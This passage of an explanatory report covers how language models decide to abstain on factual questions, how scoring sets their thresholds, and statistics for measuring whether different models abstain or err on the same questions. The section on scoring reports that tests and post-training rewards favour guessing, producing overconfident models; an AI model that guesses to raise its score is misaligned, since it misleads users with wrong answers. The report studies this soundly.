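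Real confidence varies widely between questions, so no threshold would separate known from unknown facts this neatly. But the less a model's own memory contributes to its confidence, the narrower the range of thresholds at which its abstentions indicate which facts it lacks. Outside that range, whether it abstains depends mostly on the threshold and the general difficulty of the questions.

Models probably judge a question's general difficulty largely by how familiar its names are. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, those words alone still accounted for much of the probes' success. Kandpal and colleagues found that names rare in one large text collection are usually rare in others, so two models trained on separate pages may both have low confidence about a minor poet. Even if one of them learned the poet's birthplace from a single page, both might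 still abstain.

Familiarity with a name could also lead two models to guess on the same question. A question about an obscure detail of Dante's life contains a well-known name, which may raise both models' confidence even if neither can recall the detail.

### Why scoring can lower the threshold

A model's threshold depends partly on how its developers reward answers and abstentions. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and none for an abstention, and takes away p points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c can expect c − p(1 − c) points from answering. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when

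c > p / (1 + p)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A three-point penalty raises the threshold to 75%.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on Kalai and colleagues, argue that most tests reward guessing and that this encourages overconfidence during post-training. A calibrated model that always answers will inevitably make some errors about facts mentioned only once in its training data. It could avoid these errors by abstaining, but that would not improve its score on a test that rewards guessing. In their announcement of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues add that companies seeking high scores have the same incentive to build models that attempt every question.

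The same reasoning applies to the rewards developers use in post-training. If a program gives one point for a correct answer and none for any other reply, an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer. Training will then tend to favour guesses, because some of them are right.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain how much it explains about real models. Developers can reward abstention regardless of what public tests measure, and many of their customers would prefer no answer to a wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues say it is an open question whether the differences in threshold they observed come from training objectives, human feedback or something else.

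Penalizing wrong answers can encourage models to abstain too often. AA-Omniscience's main score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and counts abstentions and partially correct answers as zero. The result is scaled to run from −100 to 100. When Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, a useless model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

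### Prompts and stated thresholds

Users can also try to set the threshold themselves. In the fourth phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level, which they raised from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated level rose, but it did not follow the instruction literally. Its behaviour fitted the formula

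stated level at which it abstained half the time = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction exactly would abstain half the time when the stated level equalled its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated level of only about 46%. It was far more cautious than the instruction required, although its caution fell quickly as its confidence rose.

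The multiplier was different for other models, at 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. A multiplier of 1 would mean that a one-point rise in confidence offset a one-point rise in the stated level. Models can therefore apply different thresholds in response to the same instruction, so testing them all with the same prompt does not ensure that they are equally cautious.

How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated level reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. When the stated level was 100%, 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions, and one made it abstain on all of them. The researchers used that one for their main test. This was a reasonable way to study how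 Gemma's confidence affected abstention, but the results do not show how Gemma would respond to a typical prompt.

Even when the researchers stated no threshold, the four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the same 1,000 questions. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4%, too few for them to analyse. All five models received the same explicit advice that it is better to be "safe than sorry". Such different rates limit how often two models can abstain on the same question.

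### How much current models differ

AA-Omniscience is a more natural test because models must write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models on it in 2025. One model attempted only 42% of the questions, and the others each attempted at least 65%, although the most accurate models answered only 39% of all the questions correctly.

The test's hallucination rate measures what a model does when it does not produce the right answer:

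hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 25%, because it got 10 of the remaining 40 wrong. It abstained on the other 75%, though in real results this share can also include partially correct answers. The rate is therefore a rough guide to a model's threshold for answering, although it also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

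Artificial Analysis revised its *AA-Omniscience* test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On the revised version, v1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting, answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The difference, about 22%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly, which was about 69% of those it did not get right.

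Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly, and that it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 37%. Fable abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 10%, so on at least 27% of the questions, Carbon abstained or answered only in part while Fable gave a full answer, right or wrong. The two models' accuracy differed by only about nine points, so most of the difference in their abstentions must come from how they treat uncertain answers.

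A model can have a very low hallucination rate without knowing much. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis recorded its lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is so small that it probably lacks most of the facts the largest models can recall. A small model that nearly always abstains would also abstain on almost every question that a larger model declined, but that overlap would not be evidence that the two had learned from similar text.

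Models from the same developer also differ in how readily they abstain. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate on the older set rose 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, accuracy on that set rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, correct and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed the same. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, extra answers that are right half the time don't change the score, so two developers could choose very different thresholds around that level of accuracy without affecting their scores.

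### How similar post-training could align abstentions

Post-training could also make models more alike. Suppose two developers train models on different text but use the same penalty for wrong answers and similar examples of when to abstain. The models' thresholds should move closer together. Both models are already less confident on many of the same difficult questions, so they should abstain together more often, even though neither has learned or forgotten any facts. In the example of the 100 obscure questions, this would happen if both developers raised the thresholds from 0.44 to 0.50.

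This is a prediction from the evidence on confidence and thresholds, since none of these studies compared the abstentions of two models with matching post-training. The differences between successive Claude models are a reason for caution. Models from one developer can have very different hallucination rates, even though they presumably share more of their post-training than models from rival developers do.

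Developers could also make models abstain on the same questions without changing the models themselves. Xiao and colleagues propose using their shared predictor to decide when a model's answer is reliable enough to show to the user. At an allowed error rate of 5%, the predictor let Llama3-70B answer 30.0% more of the questions than Llama's own confidence did. If several companies adopted this predictor, their products would tend to withhold answers to the same questions. The predictor can account for which model wrote an answer, but it has no access to that model's activations, where Ashuach and colleagues found the small signal that distinguishes one model's memory from another's.

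## How co-abstention is measured

If model A declines 300 of 1,000 questions and model B declines 200, they may have declined anywhere from 0 to 200 of the same questions. To measure the overlap, a researcher has to compare their responses question by question.

### From responses to a two-by-two table

The researcher starts with a set of questions that have known answers, which rules out abstentions on questions nobody could answer. Every model receives the same questions and prompt, and has no access to search if the aim is to test parametric knowledge. The researcher repeats the test several times, because a model that picks its words partly at random may answer on one run and abstain on the next. A judge, usually another language model, then labels each response as an answer or an abstention.

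Some responses are hard to label. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked models about features added to the game Minecraft after a cut-off date. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B both had older pages from the game's wiki to read. Gemma said that the pages did not contain the answer, while Qwen said that the item did not exist and would therefore provide 0 points. The researchers call Qwen's response a premise denial and do not count it as an abstention. If they did, the two models would co-abstain on this question. When they applied that looser rule to the whole test, their findings about retrieval held, but those about extended reasoning and release dates changed.

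Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention more broadly, so a response that adds caveats or answers only part of a question can count. Researchers using different definitions could therefore find different amounts of overlap in the same responses.

Once every response has a label, the researcher can count the four possible outcomes for each pair of models. In this invented example, A and B both abstain on 150 questions.

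| | B abstains | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **A answers** | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Literature searches found no study that reports such tables for pairs of current models. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) measures what it calls "abstain overlap", but it compares one model's abstentions in different languages.

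The closest data come from *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should carry out one task and decline the other. *AgentAbstain* counted how many models passed each task. On 86% of the tasks that called for abstention, some models passed and others failed. If k models abstain on a task, k(k − 1)/2 pairs of models co-abstain on it, so these counts give the average overlap across all 136 pairs of models, but they do not show which models overlap. The tasks also test whether a model declines to act when it should, rather than whether it can recall a fact.

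### What each overlap figure answers

If A and B abstained independently, they would both decline about 60 questions (0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000). They both declined 150, which is 90 more than expected by chance.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's rate when A abstains | 150 / 300 | 0.50 | How often a user who gets no answer from A gets none from B |
| A's rate when B abstains | 150 / 200 | 0.75 | The same for a user who starts with B |
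| Jaccard index | 150 / (150 + 150 + 50) | 0.43 | What share of the questions declined by at least one model both declined |
| Phi coefficient | (0.15 − 0.06) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) | 0.49 | How strongly the two sets of abstentions correlate |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) | 0.47 | How far the models agree beyond chance, as a share of the most they could |
| Odds ratio | (150 × 650) / (150 × 50) | 13 | How many times higher A's odds of abstaining are when B abstains |

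The conditional rates in the first two rows are the easiest to interpret, but they need to be compared with the models' overall abstention rates. B's 0.50 is high because B declines only 20% of all questions. If B declined half of all questions, it would reach 0.50 with no connection to A. The two conditional rates can also differ widely, so "75% overlap" is ambiguous unless the researcher says which model's abstentions are the denominator.

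The Jaccard index does not correct for overlap that occurs by chance. Two unrelated models that each decline 90% of questions would have an index of about 0.82, while two that each decline 5% would have one of about 0.03.

Phi allows for chance, but its value also depends on how many easy questions the set contains. If the researcher added 9,000 questions that both models answered, phi would rise from 0.49 to 0.60 and the odds ratio from 13 to 193, although the models would still decline the same questions. The Jaccard index and the conditional rates would not change.

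The models made the same decision on 80% of the questions, mostly because both answered 650 of them. If each model had abstained independently at its own rate, they would have been expected to agree on 62%. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds that expected level. It equals phi when two models abstain equally often and is lower when their rates differ, so a low kappa can reflect a difference in how often the models abstain or in which questions they decline.

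The odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Model A abstains on 75% of the questions that model B abstains on and about 19% of those that B answers. The odds ratio is therefore about 13, although A is only about four times as likely to abstain when B does. The odds ratio also becomes infinite if one model abstains only on questions where the other does too, even if it abstained only twice.

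### How unequal rates limit overlap

Models A and B can share at most 200 abstentions, because B makes only 200. If A abstained on all of those questions too, phi would be 0.76 and the Jaccard index 0.67. Because phi can't reach 1 for these two models, a value of 0.49 is closer to the maximum than it looks.

The limit is much lower when one model abstains far more often than the other. If A declines 5% of questions and B declines 40%, the Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.125 and phi cannot exceed 0.28, even if B declines every question that A declines.

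Real models can refuse questions at very different rates. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tested models on SimpleQA and found that Gemma-3-12B refused 16% of the questions and Qwen2.5-72B refused 74%, although each answered only about 5% correctly. The Jaccard index for their refusals would be about 0.15 if the refusals were unrelated, and at most 0.22 if Qwen refused everything that Gemma refused. This range is so narrow that the index would barely show whether the two models' refusals were related.

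One remedy is to compare the models at equal abstention rates, for example by taking the 20% of questions on which each is least confident. This shows whether they are unsure about the same questions, but not how often a user would get no answer from both. Publishing all four counts (both models abstain, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does) lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

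### Why independently built models still overlap

Some questions are hard for any model, so even models trained on separate text can co-abstain more often than they would by chance. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written computer programs can likewise fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are hard for any program. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each output, which works best if the programs fail independently.

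Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. For language models, let x be a question and θ(x) the probability that a model picked at random from those that developers might build abstains on it. Two models picked independently both abstain on that question with probability θ(x)². The rate of joint abstention over the whole set is the average of θ², and since the variance of any quantity is the average of its squares minus the square of its average,

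joint abstention = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is zero only if every question is equally likely to cause an abstention. If some questions are more likely to cause one than others, independently built models will, on average, co-abstain more often than expected by chance.

Suppose that two models each abstain with probability 0.9 on 20% of questions and with probability 0.05 on the other 80%. The average is 0.22, so the joint abstention rate expected by chance is 4.8%. The true rate is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 16.4%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives a conditional form of this calculation for failures. Applied to abstentions, it puts the second model's rate when the first abstains at the average plus the ratio of the variance to the average, which is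 75% here, compared with 22% overall. Phi is 0.67, higher than in the example of A and B, although these two models have nothing in common except the questions.

The formula gives the average overlap across many possible pairs of models, so two particular models may overlap less. It also assumes that one model's behaviour on a question does not affect the other's. That assumption could fail if a developer trained one model on the other's output. Popov and Littlewood raise a similar problem for programs that engineers debug together on the same tests.

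*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether real programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If failures were independent, the programs' separate failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests.

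One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed 936, including all of those. The pair's Jaccard index was therefore only 0.35 and its phi 0.59, the highest values possible with such unequal failure rates.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer allowed for only one of these values. The researchers told the programmers, who were students, not to discuss the project but let them consult any books. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate mistakes that the problem itself makes likely from mistakes that came from shared sources, and the same difficulty arises with language models.

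Different methods of development can reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to teams that deliberately work in different ways. If θ_A and θ_B are the abstention probabilities under two methods, then

joint abstention = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if the questions that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. If each method still finds 20% of the questions hard, but no question is hard under both, joint abstention falls to 2.0%, below the 4.8% that chance predicts. Developers might lower the covariance by training one model mainly on general web pages and another mainly on specialist archives. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely for software, and it seems unlikely for language models too,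 since large text collections tend to cover the same facts poorly.

### Estimating excess overlap

The 90 shared abstentions beyond chance in the example of A and B are a poor measure of what the models have in common, because question difficulty alone creates overlap. A better estimate compares the observed 150 with a null model, which calculates how many co-abstentions would occur without the link the researcher wants to detect. The null model that produced the figure of 60 accounts only for the two models' abstention rates.

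One improvement is to stratify the questions, or divide them into groups of similar difficulty, and calculate the expected overlap within each group. Fact frequency, the number of training documents that contain a fact, is a natural basis for the groups. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 questions concern rare facts. A declines 240 of these and B declines 160, while on the other 600 questions A declines 60 and B declines 40. The expected overlap is 96 among the rare facts (240 × 160 / 400) and 4 among the others (60 × 40 / 600). The total expected overlap rises from 60 to 100, so the excess falls from 90 to 50. Some of those 50 may still come from difficulty, because facts in the same group vary in difficulty.

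A latent-factor model does not require the researcher to measure difficulty directly. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use one to describe errors on true-or-false questions, and the same form can describe abstentions. It gives each model j a score on each question,

Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j

and the model abstains if the score falls below a cut-off that matches its overall abstention rate. U is how easy the question is for every model, ξ_j is random variation specific to model j, and both follow a standard normal distribution. If ρ is 0, the models abstain independently. As it approaches 1, the same questions become hard for all of them.

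The shared term limits how much adding models can reduce error. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if each model has an error rate ε below one half, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of them has an error rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the combined error rate cannot fall below about 12%.

For A and B, a ρ of about 0.74 reproduces all 150 co-abstentions. Some value of ρ will fit any two models that overlap more than chance predicts, so this fit is not evidence that difficulty explains the overlap. The method becomes informative with many models, because a single value of ρ then has to fit every pair. A pair that overlaps more than that value predicts may share something that the others do not.

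Another approach is to shuffle the data. The researcher makes a grid with a row for each question and a column for each model, and marks each abstention with a 1 and each answer with a 0. The researcher then finds two models and two questions where one model abstained only on the first question and the other only on the second, and swaps the two models' entries. Each swap preserves the total number of abstentions for every model and every question. After thousands of swaps, the grid is shuffled. A pair's average number of co-abstentions over many shuffled grids estimates how often the two models would co-abstain if only these totals mattered, and the excess is the observed count minus this average.

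This method also needs more than two models. If A and B were the only columns, a question that both declined would have a total of two, so every shuffled grid would contain the same 150 co-abstentions. With more columns, the number of co-abstentions can change for individual pairs, but the sum across all pairs stays the same. The shuffle can therefore show that two models from one developer overlap more than other pairs do, but not that the models as a whole overlap unusually often.

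### When adjusting for difficulty hides shared data

If the web archive that every developer uses lacks the page giving a minor poet's birthplace, every model may abstain when asked where the poet was born. A latent-factor model would treat the question as hard, and the shuffle would preserve its high number of abstentions. Either method would attribute the overlap to difficulty, even though a gap in the shared data caused it.

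Stratifying by fact frequency can have the same effect, particularly if the researcher counts documents in a collection that all the models learned from, because a low count then reflects the gap they share. A measure from outside these models would be safer, such as how many reference works state the fact or how often models trained on separate text can recall it. Both would take more work to obtain and would still measure difficulty imperfectly.

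How much excess remains can depend heavily on the null model. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly repeated answers from a single model cluster when the most common answer is wrong. They compared this clustering with the predictions of three null models. For models in the GPT-4.1 family, the simplest null model, which spread wrong answers evenly over the options, reproduced 34% to 55% of the clustering. The second gave each question its own popular wrong answers, estimated from runs other than the one being predicted. It reproduced 81% to 93% of the clustering on a multiple-choice science test, but only 59% to 78% on competition mathematics problems. The third also let the popularity of those answers vary from run to run, and it predicted 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed clustering on the mathematics problems.

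The variation between runs may not have come from the models, because 53 people collected the GPT-4.1 answers using their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether biases in the training data caused the preferences for particular wrong answers. A researcher who adjusts co-abstention for difficulty faces the same uncertainty and should report the excess under several null models.

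### Judge errors, repeated runs and confidence intervals

Judges make mistakes that can change the apparent overlap. The judge in *DeclineCraft* agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of labels in a sample of 70 responses, and most of the disagreements involved a response that abstained and then denied the premise. The judge used by Kirichenko and colleagues was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Searching for set phrases is simpler and can work when models abstain in predictable words. In *UAQFact* (2025), this method gave Llama 3 a refusal rate of 35.3% on a sample of its responses, while human annotators found a rate of 33.2%.

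If the judge makes its mistakes independently for each model, the measured overlap will usually be too low. Suppose it misses 10% of the abstentions by A and B and wrongly labels 5% of their answers as abstentions. On average, the table would show about 132 co-abstentions instead of 150, and phi would fall from 0.49 to 0.34. But judges may misread similar responses in the same way. If both models deny a question's premise and the judge labels both replies as abstentions, the table counts a co-abstention that didn't happen. Checking a random sample of responses from each cell of the table by hand would reveal either problem.

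Studies of shared errors also need a judge to decide which answers are correct. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) compared two models as judges and found kappas between 0.83 and 0.96 across four question sets. Agreement was lowest on a science set in which some questions had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one.

Random variation between runs usually lowers the measured overlap, but models may be fairly consistent. In one analysis in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, repeated draws all produced abstentions in 66.1% of cases, compared with the 8.2% expected if draws were independent and the overall abstention rate were the same. The method in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages* made the same decision in all three runs on 71% to 91% of questions, depending on the language and test.

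Researchers can correct for this variation by running each model more than once. Suppose the correlation between two runs of A is 0.80 and between two runs of B is 0.75. Even if A and B had identical tendencies to abstain, their abstentions on a single run of each would not match perfectly. Dividing the phi of 0.49 between A and B by √(0.80 × 0.75) gives 0.63, an estimate of the correlation between their underlying probabilities of abstaining. The correction assumes that the runs are independent for any given question.

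Having only 1,000 questions leaves uncertainty that asking them again does not remove. A researcher can estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing 1,000 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculating phi each time. For A and B, the middle 95% of the results would run from about 0.43 to 0.55. For the odds ratio, the interval would be about 9 to 19, or about 4 to 41 with only 100 questions in the same proportions.

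Each draw should keep all runs of a question together, since ten runs of one question provide much less information than ten different questions. Questions based on the same web page should stay together for the same reason. A study of 20 models compares 190 pairs, so about nine or ten would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance even if no pair had real excess overlap.

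## How often different models fail on the same questions

Some public leaderboards publish how hundreds of models answered each question. But most of their tests require a model to choose an answer, so the largest studies of overlap measure shared errors rather than shared abstentions.

Two models can fail on the same questions without giving the same wrong answers. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If they both fail on 150 questions but give the same wrong answer to only 50 of them, their failures still overlap heavily. If they both fail on only 40 questions, as chance predicts, but give the same wrong answer to all 40, they rarely fail together even though they always agree when they do. Co-abstention depends mainly on how often both models fail on the same question, but much of the published evidence concerns whether their wrong answers match.

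### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the largest study, uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. It also includes 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions.

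For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers took each pair of models, found the questions that both answered wrongly, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On average, the models matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and random wrong choices would match 12.7% of the time, but the models matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

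A few pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so on 97% of their shared errors, probably because Meta built one from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87% of theirs, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Training on similar web pages alone would be unlikely to produce agreement that close.

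The researchers then used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature of a pair is associated with agreement when the other features stay the same. The table gives each estimate as a change in the matching rate, in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

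On HELM, two average models from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss, and two strong models on about 74%. Choosing the second strong model from another company lowers that agreement by only about two points. Company and architecture matter more on Hugging Face. The regression explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

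None of these features directly measures how much training text the models share. Two models from one company probably share training text, but they also share post-training methods and engineers. Accuracy is no better as a proxy for shared text, since a model can improve through more text, more parameters or better training. The study shows that errors correlate across developers, but not whether shared data causes the correlation.

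### CAPA, a measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that stronger models err more alike. They devised a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. For each question, the researcher multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. If both models give 0.6 to one option and 0.4 to another, the result is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The researcher then averages the results over all questions.

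Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The first term covers agreement on right answers and the second covers agreement on wrong ones.

Suppose two models have an observed agreement of 0.75 on four-option questions. If each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.65 and CAPA is 0.28. If that average is 0.5, the expected agreement is 0.33 and CAPA is 0.63. At the same observed agreement, the weaker models are more alike because they are expected to agree on the correct answer less often.

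CAPA also improves on a plain correlation of errors, such as phi, by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the models' confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, a comparison of final choices would treat the models as opposites, although their probabilities are nearly identical.

CAPA's weakness is that it assumes independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. If one wrong option is plausible enough to attract any model, CAPA will be high even for models with nothing else in common. The simplest null model that Zhang and colleagues tested made the same assumption and reproduced only part of the clustering they observed.

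Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two difficult tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training may contribute. *Correlated Errors* used the same leaderboard, so neither study fully confirms the other.

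### Faulty keys and tempting options

Stronger models might also agree more on their errors, even if their real mistakes are no more alike, because faulty answer keys account for a larger share of those errors. Suppose a test has 20 questions with faulty keys, and every competent model is marked wrong on them for giving the same correct answer. On the other questions, suppose that two models that are both wrong match a third of the time, as they would if they guessed at random among three wrong options. Two weak models that both get 300 of these questions wrong would match on 120 of 320 shared errors, or 38%. Two strong models that both get only 40 wrong would match on about 33 of 60, or 56%.

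Tempting options have a similar effect. In the multiple-choice version of the Rosenblatt Award question, a good model will rule out Golden Gate at once. The more wrong options two models can eliminate, the more likely they are to pick the same one when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors* acknowledges that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, which would make better models more likely to pick them.

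In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined how 37 models answered MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions that Goel and colleagues also used. On 160 of the questions, each with ten options, every model was wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%, so the models' wrong answers were scattered on some questions and nearly unanimous on others.

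On seven of these questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of them, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. The strongest agreement in the set was therefore mostly evidence of flaws in the test. Bradley adds that such questions are rare and that most of the official answers are correct.

He also compared the models in pairs. The median pair both missed about 4,600 questions, and they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance by 13 standard deviations. Coincidence is practically impossible at that level, but with thousands of questions even a small effect can be that significant. With nine wrong options per question, 13 standard deviations is only about six percentage points above chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the excess was about 30 points. The two comparisons cover different models, but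 the gap between them is large enough that the strength of the agreement is much less certain than its existence.

In a smaller experiment, Bradley showed that a model may prefer an option for reasons unrelated to the question. He asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, after removing the passages that contained the answers. On three questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too, leaving only the answer options, its choices were still far from evenly spread. If other models share such preferences, they will agree on wrong answers to questions they have never seen.

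### Newer models on Colombian law

The leaderboard records cover models from 2025 and earlier. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered 305 four-option questions about Colombian law without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. If each model had failed independently at its own rate, all 15 would have been right on only about three questions, and the chance of any question being missed by all 15 would have been less than one in a million. The failures must have been concentrated on the remaining questions. This is better evidence of shared failure than a high rate of matching answers, although it doesn't show whether the models failed because they share gaps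 or because the questions were hard.

Manrique and colleagues stress that 300 of the 305 questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and they conclude that most failures reflect differences between models. This is compatible with the overlap, because fifteen models can differ greatly in how many hard questions they get right even if the same questions are hard for all of them.

When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign of shared misconceptions, but they do not compare it with the rate expected by chance, which may be high. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models choosing at random among the wrong options would average 67%. A question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

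The ten hardest questions also suggest caution. The researchers give the following likely causes:

- Three questions depended on an outside document or the details of a particular case.
- Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid.
- Three were ambiguous, contested among lawyers or flawed in their wording.
- Two concerned recent or unusually fine points of law, one of them a court ruling from after the models' training cutoffs.

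Only the last two look much like facts missing from training text. Any good model should have abstained on the questions that lacked a document, whatever pages it was trained on.

The researchers also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers took this as a sign that competence matters more than a shared developer. But this measure includes right answers, and two models that are both right on nearly 90% of questions must agree on most of them, so it is weak evidence of whether their errors are alike.

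### Forecasts and résumés

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, without giving them answer options. He defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and he concluded that the three models behave like one forecaster with some noise added.

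This conclusion is too strong, because both errors depend on the same outcome. Unless a forecast is exactly right, it is too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, which is about as high as the correlation between these models' errors.

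A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, to match the condition of independence given the truth. Spiro reports that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, which the shared outcome cannot explain. However, this is a tendency the models share rather than a gap on particular questions.

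Spiro suggests that the models inherited their biases from human writing. For questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, the correlation between human forecasters' biases and the models' was 0.87 across five subject areas. With so few subject areas, this is weak evidence at most, and the correlation was slightly negative for later questions.

The résumé task in *Correlated Errors* has a similar flaw. The researchers measured each model's error as its rating minus a human rating, so if a human rated a good candidate too low, every model that rated the candidate fairly would seem to make the same mistake.

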